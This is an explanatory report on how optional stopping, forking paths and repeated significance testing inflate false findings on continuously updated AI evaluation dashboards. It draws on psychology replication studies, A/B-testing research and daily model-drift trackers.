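# Optional stopping and forking paths in continuously updated AI evaluation dashboards

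## What live dashboards report and what a significance test assumes

An AI evaluation is a set of test tasks or conversations for an AI model and a rule for scoring what the model does. Companies, research groups and hobbyists publish the results on dashboards, public web pages that they update as new results come in. Some dashboards measure ability, for example at coding or science, and others measure behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request or flatters its user. Readers use them to judge which of two models is better, or whether a model has changed since last week. Both judgements require telling a real difference from a chance one. Statisticians have significance tests for this, but the tests keep their stated error rates only under conditions that are easy to violate when the data keep changing, mainly through optional stopping and forking paths.

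### What changes on a dashboard

The most regular change to a dashboard is the addition of new runs. A run is one pass of one model through all or part of an evaluation, under fixed settings. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a small tracker that sends the same seven prompts to the same deployed models every four hours and looks for changes between runs. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in wording cannot explain a change in score, but chance still can. The tracker also skips any model whose access key its operator has not set up, so a row may be missing for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

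Larger sites revise the tests themselves, and sometimes past scores as well. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm that combines several evaluations into one Intelligence Index, moved all its published scores to a new version of the index in August. The largest increase for any model was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top. In September the firm added two evaluations, dropped a science test on which scores had reached their ceiling, gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions and changed its grading software. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, with nine evaluations. Re-scoring keeps the models on the page comparable with one another, but a model's score in December may differ from the one a reader noted in July.

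The model behind a name can change too. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its values for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values published at launch. According to eWeek, OpenAI also regularly updates the methods used in its Safety Evaluations Hub, a dashboard of model behaviour, because older tests stop showing meaningful differences.

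Maintainers can also change the prompt version (the exact wording of the instructions to the model) or the harness (the software that sends the model its tasks, gives it tools and collects its answers). Readers make choices too. INTIMA Benchmark's *Model Responses Classification Dashboard*, which sorts chatbot replies by whether they reinforce problematic behaviour or maintain boundaries, lets readers filter by model, benchmark code and classification, and each filter setting gives another comparison. Most of these changes are made for good reasons, but they become a problem when someone calculates a p-value for the result.

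### A running example and the basic terms

This report uses one invented example throughout. A dashboard runs 100 test conversations per day with each of two models, A and B. In each conversation, the model gives a correct answer, and a simulated user then insists it is wrong. The dashboard reports how often each model abandons its correct answer. The true rate is 20% for both models, every day and under every condition, so any reported difference between them is false.

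The published numbers will still usually differ. If the conversations are independent, the count for one model has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, and its daily rate falls between 12% and 28% on about 29 days in 30. The two models have the same count on only about one day in 14. Suppose that one day model A abandons 26 answers and model B abandons 14. Is this 12-point gap evidence that the models differ?

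The usual tool is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no real effect and the analyst ran the test as planned. With no real difference between the models, the standard deviation of the daily gap is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 5.7 percentage points. Tuesday's gap of 12 points is 2.1 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so Tuesday's gap counts as a finding, although a false one. The p-value of 0.03 does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the models are equal, since in this example they certainly are.

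A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values for the true difference, here from about 1 to 23 points. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of work on statistical inference, states that the method captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies run to a fixed plan. The false positive rate is how often a procedure reports an effect when there is none, which is 5% for a single planned test at the 0.05 threshold.

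All three quantities depend on results that did not occur. Judging a gap unusual requires knowing what else the same procedure could have produced, so the procedure must be settled before the data come in. If the maintainer had decided in advance to compare the models only on that Tuesday, the 5% would hold. If the maintainer instead picks Tuesday out of a month of daily gaps because its gap is large, the relevant probability is that of finding at least one such day in the month, which is far higher. Selection also invalidates 95% intervals. If the maintainer publishes an interval only when it excludes zero, every published interval misses the true difference, which is zero in this example.

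More data does not fix this problem. After 30 days each model has 3,000 conversations, and a gap of about 2 points is statistically significant, compared with about 11 points after a single day. False findings from the larger sample will therefore be smaller, but they will be less common only if the procedure that produced them was sound.

### Optional stopping and forking paths

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data and report. In the running example, the maintainer pools all conversations to date, recalculates the p-value every evening, and publishes on the first evening it drops below 0.05. Each evening's test is another chance for a false positive, so the overall false positive rate climbs well above 5%.

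Forking paths are the many reasonable choices of data, prompt and analysis that a maintainer might have made differently if the results had looked different. They can exist even when the amount of data is fixed in advance. After waiting the full 30 days as planned, the maintainer still has to decide whether to count conversations that broke off early, whether to treat a half-retraction as an abandoned answer, and whether to pool the mathematics and history questions.

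Optional stopping and forking paths need separate fixes. Committing to stop after exactly 30 days still leaves every choice of analysis open, and specifying the analysis in full doesn't prevent optional stopping if the analyst can rerun it each evening until the result is significant. Patra and Jha therefore list monitoring, which covers when the data are checked and the stopping rule, separately from the selection of results and from choices of analysis.

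The phrase "forking paths" comes from *The garden of forking paths*, in which the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) set out to correct a misunderstanding. Critics of unreliable findings had spoken of "fishing" and "p-hacking", which suggest a researcher who tries test after test and reports the best result. Researchers who had run only one test concluded that the criticism did not apply to them.

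Gelman and Loken distinguish three ways of choosing a test. Let y be the data, T the test and φ the choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. In a preregistered study, the researcher publicly commits to φ beforehand, and the test is T(y; φ). In fishing, the researcher calculates the test under many φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think a case between these two is common, in which the researcher runs only one test but makes choices that depend on the data, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). Other data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test.

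Even a single test can have an inflated error rate if the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. In the running example, suppose half the conversations concern mathematics and half history. After 30 days an analyst sees that the gap between the models is wider in mathematics and tests only that half, reasoning that a model should hold firm where it can check its own answer. Had the gap been wider in history, the analyst would have tested history instead, for the equally sensible reason that a model has less to support its answer where it cannot check it. The test is therefore significant whenever the wider gap passes the threshold. Because the halves are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. A colleague who deliberately ran both tests and reported the better one would have practically the same error rate. With four topics instead of two, the probability rises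 to 18.5%.

Gelman and Loken accept that it looks unfair to condemn researchers for analyses they never did. They answer that a p-value is a statement about data that never appeared, so anyone who relies on one must also consider how the researchers would have analysed such data. They also doubt that the choices in published work were as inevitable as they felt. For example, two studies of fertility and behaviour, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, each found significance using different days of the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

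Gelman and Loken acknowledge that none of this shows that a particular claim is false. They add that multiplicity would matter much less with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. The argument is also not an accusation of dishonesty. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call the garden of forking paths an informal model of how researchers, including themselves, work without preregistration.

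### The lesson from psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how much ordinary flexibility can add to the false positive rate. They generated 15,000 random samples with no true effect, starting from two conditions with 20 observations each, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached significance.

| Flexibility allowed | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
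|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Three conditions, with freedom to leave one out | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| First two combined | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| First three combined | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 21.5% |

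The extra observations are a mild case of optional stopping, with one additional look at the data. The other three rows are choices about data and analysis. Each has a counterpart on a dashboard, such as a second way of scoring an abandoned answer or a third model that drops out of the comparison. The four separate rates add up to 41.5%, less than the combined 60.7%, because every outcome can be tested with every set of conditions and every control variable, at either sample size. Even at the stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the full combination gives a false positive in more than a fifth of samples.

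Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people, using optional stopping and forking paths together. They reported that 20 students were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, after hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after a control song (p = 0.040). Everything in the report was true, but it left out that the experiment had 34 participants and a third song, that the students answered about a dozen questions, and that the experimenters checked the results after every ten or so participants with no fixed stopping point. It also left out that the difference was not significant (p = 0.33) without controlling for the age of each student's father.

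The 60.7% is the simulated error rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms when no effect exists. The simulation does not measure how many researchers do so or how often they study effects that are real. It therefore cannot establish that most published results in psychology could be false positives, although Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the article shook the field by suggesting this.

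*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals, using preregistered analysis plans. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. If all the original effects had been real and correctly estimated, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Original results with p below 0.001 replicated in 20 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 11 for those with p above 0.04.

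As the Collaboration warns, a failed replication does not prove the original was a false positive, since an unnoticed difference in sample or setting may be responsible. Its members consider selective publication and reporting a plausible explanation, but their design cannot separate these from flexible analysis. Later work has found a somewhat higher replication rate, but the overall pattern is the same. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated 49% of 164 papers from 54 journals, and the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

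A companion project comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of analysis, because the data stayed the same. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts re-examined each of 100 papers in their own way. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow tolerance. 74% led to the same conclusion, so a different choice of method changed the conclusion in about a quarter of them.

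### Cost and flexibility

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) compares three kinds of research by how easy it is to make another attempt and how many defensible choices the researcher has. Studies of human subjects offer many choices, but each new attempt takes money, ethics review and time. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard measures leave fewer choices. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents are easy to repeat and also offer many choices. Another trial takes seconds and costs cents, and the researcher can vary the wording, model, settings, retries and scoring. Vaccaro concludes that the difficulty of making another attempt no longer limits searching through these choices, and that abandoned attempts usually leave no trace in the published work.

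"Cents" understates the cost of the strongest models. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that an average task in its index cost $3.25 with the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5. A chart from the same firm, which Willison discussed later that summer, showed a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at about $0.03. A day of the running example, with 200 conversations, would therefore cost between roughly $6 and $650, and probably less, because a short conversation takes less work than most index tasks. A hobbyist might hesitate at $650, but it is far less than a psychology laboratory costs.

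Much of the search can be done with conversations already on file. Suppose the maintainer tries five prompt versions, and can then choose among three exclusion rules, two ways of scoring and four topics. That makes 120 specifications, where a specification is one complete set of choices. If there is no true difference in any of them, six will be significant at the 0.05 level on average. Only the five prompt versions require new conversations. Some dashboards keep detailed records. Epoch AI, a research group, stores the prompt, response and score for every question on its Benchmarking Hub. Such records let outsiders check a result, but they also let anyone try another exclusion rule without running the model again.

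## How repeated looks at growing data produce false findings

In the running example, a maintainer who tests the pooled data every evening and publishes at the first p < 0.05 has a more than 25% chance of reporting a false difference within a month, compared with 5% for a single test.

### Thirty evenings with the running example

The standard error of the pooled difference (its typical distance from the true difference) is 5.7 percentage points on day 1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of days. A difference reaches p < 0.05 when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

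| Day | Conversations per model | Standard error (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 300 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The required difference and the chance fluctuations shrink at the same pace, so the probability of a significant result on any single evening is 5%. But the maintainer has 30 such evenings and needs only one significant result. If the Tuesday with the 12-point gap is the first day, the gap exceeds the required 11.1 points and the maintainer publishes it. Had data collection continued and the later days shown no gap, the pooled difference would have fallen to 1.2 points by day 10 and 0.4 by day 30, both far from significant. New data tend to shrink a chance gap, but the maintainer's rule stops data collection before this can happen.

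Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the error rates in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). The rate becomes noticeably high even before the number of tests is very large, as shown by the rounded figures from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978). The right-hand column gives the rate for the same number of independent tests, each on separate data.

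| Number of looks at p < 0.05 | At least one false positive, pooled data | At least one false positive, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Thirty looks give a false positive rate of about 28%. In September 2026, Abtestly, which sells software for A/B tests (experiments that show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors), found a similar rate by simulating 20,000 experiments with no real difference between the versions. One test at the end gave a false positive in about 5% of experiments, and 28 daily tests gave at least one in 27.7%. Patra and Jha simulated 100 looks and found a rate of 37.6%. A tracker that runs every four hours, as LLM Weather does, could test its pooled data 180 times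 in a month, which would put its rate at around 40%.

These figures assume that the measured difference follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation when each look adds 100 conversations per model but can fail when there is a look after every result. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces the 1969 figures for outcomes that are a win for one side or the other. With a test after each of 50 pairs, the false positive rate is 17%, compared with 32% under the normal assumption. None of the first five tests can be significant, because even five wins out of five give p = 0.06.

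### Why the rate rises slowly and never stops rising

If the maintainer tested each day's new conversations separately, the 30 tests would be independent and the chance of at least one false positive would be 79%. When each test instead pools all the conversations so far, the tests share data. Half of the data are new on day 2, but only one-thirtieth are new on day 30, and the correlation between the results on days 29 and 30 is √(29/30), or 0.98. A difference that is well short of significance on day 29 will therefore hardly ever become significant on day 30. For this reason, Ludbrook considers the usual correction for independent tests too severe for a planned series of looks.

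The number of looks therefore matters less than how much the data have grown since the first one. In the table, each doubling from 5 looks onwards adds roughly five percentage points. The first week of a new comparison carries more risk than any later week. This is a problem for dashboards because a newly released model attracts the most attention in its first days.

If the pooled data are tested on days 1, 100 and 10,000, 99% of the data in each later test is new since the one before. Each test is therefore nearly independent, with its own 5% chance of a false positive. If the data keep growing and tests continue at this spacing indefinitely, a false positive is certain. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest swings of a pooled difference, measured in standard errors, grow roughly as √(2 ln ln n) after n observations, even when the true difference is zero, so they eventually cross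 any fixed threshold.

With unlimited looks, the chance of a false positive reaches 100%, but getting close to that can take a very long time. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's remark that the iterated logarithm "increases with fabulous slowness". Good thought the objection more theoretical than practical, because an experimenter would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard errors. This is a fair answer to concerns about the 100% figure and the strict thresholds that physicists use, but it is a poor defence of p < 0.05. At that threshold, a maintainer who looks daily has a 14% chance of a false positive after five days and a 53% chance after nearly three years.

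*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) objects to this calculation. It argues that a researcher who stops and reports one test makes a claim about that test at that sample size, and that the error rate for that claim is still 5%. The higher rate, on this view, applies to a claim about the full series of tests, which the researcher never made. The argument is consistent with its own definition of the error rate, but it does not help a dashboard reader who wants to know how often such announcements appear when the models are the same. Under the maintainer's rule, one appears in 28% of months under either definition.

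### Exaggeration when the difference is real

Stopping on significance also exaggerates real differences. Suppose model A really abandons 21% of its correct answers and model B 20%. A maintainer who stops on the first evening with a significant result can only report a difference above that day's threshold, which is 11 points on day 1, 6.4 on day 3, 3.5 on day 10 and 2.0 on day 30. Every significant result in the first month is therefore at least double the true difference of 1 point. The threshold does not fall to 1 point until about day 125.

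Some of these results also point the wrong way. On day 1 the test has a 5.4% chance of being significant, barely more than if the models were equal. Significant differences on that day average 13 points in size, and about three in ten wrongly show model B giving in more often. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a 2014 simulation by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin with similar results. In their example, a study had a 6% chance of detecting the real effect (its power). Significant results overstated the effect 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

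*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that significant estimates are too large on average even in a study of fixed size, and that the exaggeration is worse when power is low. A maintainer who waits until day 30 and publishes only if the difference is significant will publish in about 16% of months and report an average difference of 2.6 points. Publishing every day-30 difference would give an average of 1 point, which is the true difference. Stopping early applies the same filter when the estimates are noisiest.

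Medical statisticians have studied this in trials with planned early stopping. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022), trials that stop early because the treatment seems to work can overestimate its effect substantially, particularly when they are small. Trials that continue to the end underestimate it slightly. Similarly, a dashboard's estimates are slightly too low in months without an announcement, but few people will quote those estimates.

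The exaggeration grows as an evaluation falls further short of the data it needs. In a second simulation, Abtestly gave one version of the page a real advantage of 10%, and stopping at the first significant look produced an average reported advantage of roughly 20%. The company deliberately gave the test only about 40% of the visitors it needed, reasoning that people are most tempted to stop early when a test is slow. The shortfall is larger in the running example, where an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference would take about 25,500 conversations per model, more than eight times what the dashboard collects in a month.

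### Looking and acting

Looking at the data does no harm by itself. A team that checks the difference every evening but always reports on day 30, using only that day's test, has a false positive rate of 5%. It will see at least one significant evening in 28% of months but won't report it. Since only 5% of months end with a significant result, fewer than one in five of the months with a significant evening are still significant on day 30. A reader who doubts a newly reported gap can often resolve the doubt by waiting, if the dashboard keeps adding to the same pool of data.

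Daily checks are also useful for catching faults. *Peeking at A/B tests*, a blog post on two papers about continuous monitoring, recommends watching for abnormal movements to abandon a harmful or faulty test quickly, without drawing conclusions about which version is better. On a dashboard, the team would watch for a broken harness or a model returning empty replies. These checks stay separate from the comparison between models only if the team searches for faults equally hard whichever model is ahead.

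Keeping to the plan takes discipline because software rarely enforces it. Abtestly states that its standard test will show a significant result on day 3 as readily as on day 30, and that nothing in the product prevents a customer from acting on it. In medicine, Pocock reported a survey of cancer trials registered between 1972 and 1975, in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running, most often every four to six months. Of the 38 who gave information about their rules for stopping early, 22 had none.

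Pocock advised keeping interim results from participating doctors. A small committee, perhaps one statistician and one clinician from outside the trial, would follow the figures and present them in full only when the difference was large enough to end the trial. Doctors who saw an interesting but non-significant difference might drop out, take patients off the treatment that seemed worse, or interfere with the randomisation. Pocock was even more worried about early publication, which could prejudice the whole medical community before the full results were known. Early publication had happened in at least 7 of the 40 trials.

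### Why a public page weakens the defence

A live dashboard shows every interim result to everyone, the opposite of what Pocock recommended. Even if its maintainer issues only one planned comparison at the end of the month, any reader, journalist or rival laboratory can choose when to quote the page.

Suppose the companies behind models A and B both watch the dashboard, and each will publicise the first evening on which its own model is significantly better. The models are equal, so each company has about a 14% chance of getting such an evening within the month. The chance that at least one does is 28%, the same as for the maintainer who stopped on significance. Here the companies quoting the data do the optional stopping, rather than the person collecting it. Neither company has altered the data, and each can link to a genuine page with a correctly calculated p-value.

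*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) explains that part of the appeal of a p-value is that many readers can use the same one. A cautious reader can insist on 0.01 where another accepts 0.05, and each knows their risk of a false positive. If someone chose when to report the p-value because it was low, it no longer measures that risk for anyone who relies on it, including people who have never seen the dashboard.

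A reader's risk of seeing a false finding depends on why they looked at the dashboard, even when the numbers are the same. Someone who checks it on the 15th of the month because they have to choose a model that day has the ordinary 5% chance of a false positive. The chance is much higher for someone who looks because a striking screenshot is circulating, since people would not have shared it if the results had been unremarkable. Maintainers can show the date of the planned analysis next to the live figures, or use statistical methods that stay valid whenever a reader looks. Many live dashboards have no planned end, so they have no final analysis with a protected error rate for readers to wait for.

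### How often people stop on significance

The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from commercial A/B testing, where customers watch their own experiment on a live dashboard and can end it at any time. Johari and colleagues reproduce the screen from a test in which both versions of the page were identical. The line for "chance to beat baseline" still climbs above 95% for a while, and a customer who stopped then would have declared a winner. They argue that customers watch continuously to find real effects quickly, and that this is reasonable. Two of the three had worked at Optimizely, the testing company that deployed the new method, and the third advised it. Their paper shows that watching can lead to a false finding, but it does not measure how many customers stop because of what they see.

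Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, tried to count the customers who stop an experiment because of the confidence level they see. They had daily records of 2,101 experiments that 916 customer accounts started on Optimizely in April 2014, before Optimizely changed its statistics. The dashboard rounded its "confidence" figure, so an experiment at 89.4% appeared as 89% and one at 89.6% as 90%. For experiments this close to 89.5%, which side they fall on is practically random. If those just above 89.5% end more often than those just below it, customers must be reacting to the displayed number.

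In the analyses that detected a jump, the researchers found that the odds of ending an experiment rose five- to eightfold at a displayed confidence of 90%. The team estimated that 57% of experimenters whose tests came near that level stopped because they had reached it. About 73% of all the experiments had no real effect. Among experiments stopped this way at 90% confidence, the share of announced effects that were false rose from 33% to 42%. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, a December 2018 revision, estimated instead that 73% of experimenters stopped for this reason and that the false share rose from 33% to 40%.

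The size of that revision is one reason for caution. Another is that the jump depends on how wide a band around the line the analyst examines and which curve they fit. Of the 29 combinations Berman and colleagues report for the 90% line, 9 show a jump at their lenient threshold of p < 0.1. At 95%, where the platform by default labelled a version the winner, 5 of 29 do. *Study of p-hacking optional stopping seems p-hacked* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, relays an anonymous reader's complaint that the study itself seemed p-hacked. Berman and colleagues answer that straight lines suit narrow bands and curves suit wide ones, and that the jumps appear roughly where each should work. Still, the evidence for some early stopping looks stronger than the evidence for the figure of 57% or 73%.

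Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found the opposite in 2,270 experiments run by 242 firms on another platform. If firms stopped experiments on reaching significance, final p-values should cluster just below the threshold. They found essentially no such clustering at several thresholds, even when they included every outcome on the dashboard (more than 16,000 p-values).

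An earlier working paper from the project, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), shows how much the method could have missed. In a slightly larger sample, 29.9% of experiments had a p-value below 0.05 at some daily look, so most customers who intended to stop on significance would never have had the chance. The test would have detected the practice at least 95% of the time if 30% of experiments had been run with that intention, 76% of the time if 20% had, and about 20% of the time if 10% had. The result rules out stopping on significance at the scale that Berman and colleagues describe, at least among these firms, but the test could have missed it in a minority of experiments.

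The working paper suggests why the platforms might differ. Optimizely had a free tier for at least part of the period, whereas every firm on the other platform paid a monthly fee. The Optimizely study measured whether visitors clicked anywhere on the page, and the other measured whether they bought something, where a firm that fools itself loses money. The other platform's design cannot explain its users' restraint, since its dashboard moved any result that passed 95% from a "pending" list to an "actionable" one and changed the result's colour.

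Neither study covers AI evaluations. *Let Them Peek* (2026), by researchers at Meta, still gives frequent early stopping as a reason for developing new methods. If incentives explain the difference between the two platforms, public AI dashboards probably have more in common with the free one. A shop that stops a test too early bears the loss itself, whereas someone who quotes a chance gap between two models usually loses nothing, and the company whose model came out ahead may gain from it.

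## Daily trackers that test whether a model has got worse

Some dashboards run their own significance tests. They give a model the same tasks every day and report a decline when its score falls by more than chance should produce. They are mainly for programmers who suspect that a provider has changed a model without changing its name. Two such trackers, MarginLab and AI Stupid Level, use quite different methods.

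### What the two trackers measure

MarginLab tracks Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with Claude models. Every day it runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, and publishes the pass rate (the share of tasks solved). Its aim, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, is to detect "statistically significant degradations". MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the strongest available model, so a change in the pass rate may come from Claude Code as well as the model.

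MarginLab tests daily, weekly and monthly pass rates at p < 0.05. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 percentage points with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400 to count as significant. The daily threshold treats each task as a coin toss. At a pass rate of 55%, the standard error for 50 tasks is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 50), or 7.0 points, and 1.96 times that is 13.8. The same formula gives 5.2 points for a week and 2.6 for four weeks, so MarginLab's thresholds for the two longer windows are slightly lenient. If the coin-toss model were right, their false positive rates would be about 7% and 8%.

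AI Stupid Level covers more models and tests them more often. On 8 November 2026, its *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* page listed 25 models from six providers. The site runs coding tasks every four hours, and reasoning and tool-use tasks once a day. It applies a separate change-point detector to each model on each of the three kinds of task, for a total of 75 detectors. A change-point detector is a rule that raises an alarm when the level of a series seems to have shifted.

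The site also runs an hourly check, called a canary, for sudden collapses. Each model gets two attempts at each of two fixed test problems. The site then compares the last 6 hours and the last 24 hours with the week before, using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups whose spreads may differ. An alarm requires both a fall of at least 12 points and p < 0.01.

AI Stupid Level also sells a router that sends each customer's request to whichever model currently tests best. The company therefore benefits commercially if people believe that models change overnight. A false alarm can also divert requests from a model, because by default the router ranks any model with an open alarm behind every model without one.

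### False alarms across days, windows and models

Each of MarginLab's daily tests uses new results instead of a growing pool. At a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is therefore 79%, the figure given earlier for independent tests. Half of the false alarms would be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one false decline is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or 53%. The weekly and monthly tests raise both chances, but by less than tests on new data would, because they reuse the daily results.

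A site that ran this daily test on 25 models would report about 19 false declines a month, with at least one on nearly half of all days. Someone looking for any model that got worse this week would usually find a false decline, though someone who checks only the model they use would rarely see one.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 30 daily tests requires p < 0.0017 on each test, which with 50 tasks means a change of 22 points. Tracking 25 models for a month raises that to 28 points, about half of the tasks that a model with a 55% pass rate solves. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper that compares five detectors for monitoring machine-learning systems, reports the same trade-off. Under continuous monitoring, small false positive rates add up to frequent alerts, and a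 Bonferroni correction reduces the alerts but often causes detectors to miss real changes.

### Why a fixed set of tasks is less noisy

The 79% figure depends on the coin-flip formula, which overstates the daily noise when the tasks stay the same. In the running example, the daily count of abandoned answers has a standard deviation of 4 if every conversation has the same 20% risk. But the dashboard might reuse the same 100 prompts, with the model always giving in on 15 of them, never giving in on 75, and giving in half the time on the other 10. The average would still be 20, but only 10 prompts could vary from day to day, so the standard deviation would fall to 1.6.

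*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for the variance of the average score on n tasks, (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n, where x is the model's chance of solving a given task and σ² is the variance of its score on that task across repeated answers. Var(x) comes from which tasks the evaluation happens to contain, and E[σ²] comes from the model answering differently each time. If a tracker repeats the same tasks, only E[σ²] contributes to the day-to-day variance. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so the day-to-day variance is two-thirds of what the coin-flip formula gives.

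Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from the choice of tasks and from repeated runs on many benchmarks. For SWE-Bench-Pro, which has 731 tasks, the companion website *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026) gives a typical standard error of 1.6 points in total and 1.3 points from the choice of tasks alone. Since variances add, repeated runs of the same tasks should have a standard error of √(1.6² − 1.3²), or about 0.9 points, which is 58% of the total standard error.

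If the same ratio holds for MarginLab's 50 tasks, the daily standard error is about 4.1 points instead of 7.0. The 13.8-point threshold is then more than three standard errors from zero, and the chance of a false alarm in a month of daily tests is about 2% instead of 79%. But MarginLab would also miss real declines that it could detect, because a daily change of about 8 points would already be significant.

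The true noise could be higher than this estimate. Every model in Wang's data failed the same 39% of SWE-Bench-Pro tasks, and tasks that always fail add no noise. MarginLab uses a curated subset, which may contain a smaller share of such tasks. Tasks run on the same day also share conditions. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, pointed out in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage that overloaded servers can change the score. Server overload affects many tasks at once, which neither formula allows for.

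A tracker can avoid this guesswork by measuring its own noise. The simplest way is to calculate how much daily scores vary over a long period with no known change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same model, so any alarm is false.

Ignoring the choice of tasks reduces the noise but also narrows the conclusion. Wang points out that this is appropriate only for someone who cares about those particular tasks. MarginLab can more easily show that Claude Code has become worse at the 50 test problems than at programming in general.

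### How a change-point detector works

A test of each day's score discards what happened on the days before. If a model scores five points below its average for eight days in a row, no single day may be remarkable, but the run of low scores is. AI Stupid Level uses the Page-Hinkley test, which adds such shortfalls together. For each model and kind of task, the detector goes through four steps a day:

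1. Take the median of the day's scores.
2. Subtract it from the average of all days so far, then subtract a small tolerance, δ.
3. Add the result to a running total, which rises on bad days and falls on ordinary ones.
4. Raise an alarm if the total is more than a threshold, λ, above its lowest point so far.

The site sets δ at 0.01 and λ at 0.30 for coding and reasoning. For tool use, the total must exceed 0.50 on three daily runs in a row. If scores run from 0 to 1, these values equal a tolerance of 1 point out of 100 and thresholds of 30 and 50 points. A detector becomes active after ten days of data.

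Suppose a model scores 70 every day for 20 days, then drops to 64 and stays there. On the first low day, the average is 69.7 and the shortfall is 5.7. Subtracting the tolerance of 1 leaves 4.7, which is added to the total. The next day the total rises by 4.5, because the low scores are pulling the average down. The total passes 30 and raises the alarm on the eighth low day. A 12-point drop would raise it on the fourth.

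A 3-point drop would never raise the alarm. After 40 days at 67, the average has fallen to 68, the daily shortfall no longer exceeds the tolerance, and the total stops rising at about 25. With 60 days of earlier scores instead of 20, the average falls more slowly and the alarm comes on day 19. AI Stupid Level restarts a detector whenever it changes the task configuration, so small, lasting declines are harder to catch for a while after each change.

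The random noise in real scores cancels only partly, although AI Stupid Level says it cancels out because it has no consistent sign. A sum of random numbers wanders, and the tolerance is what keeps pulling the total back down. The table shows roughly how often chance alone would push one of 75 detectors over the threshold, if they all used the same threshold. The figures are calculated assuming that the days are independent and that the model's usual level is known.

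| Threshold λ | Alarm after a lasting 6-point drop | False alarms, daily noise of 3 points | False alarms, daily noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Day 4 | One every 3 days | More than one a day |
| 30 points | Day 8 | One every 100 days | One every 8 days |
| 60 points | Day 20 | One in 200 years | One a year |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 60 nearly eliminates false alarms but delays detection by another 12 days. At a threshold of 30, increasing the noise from 3 points to 4 makes false alarms more than ten times as frequent, so a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another whose scores are noisier.

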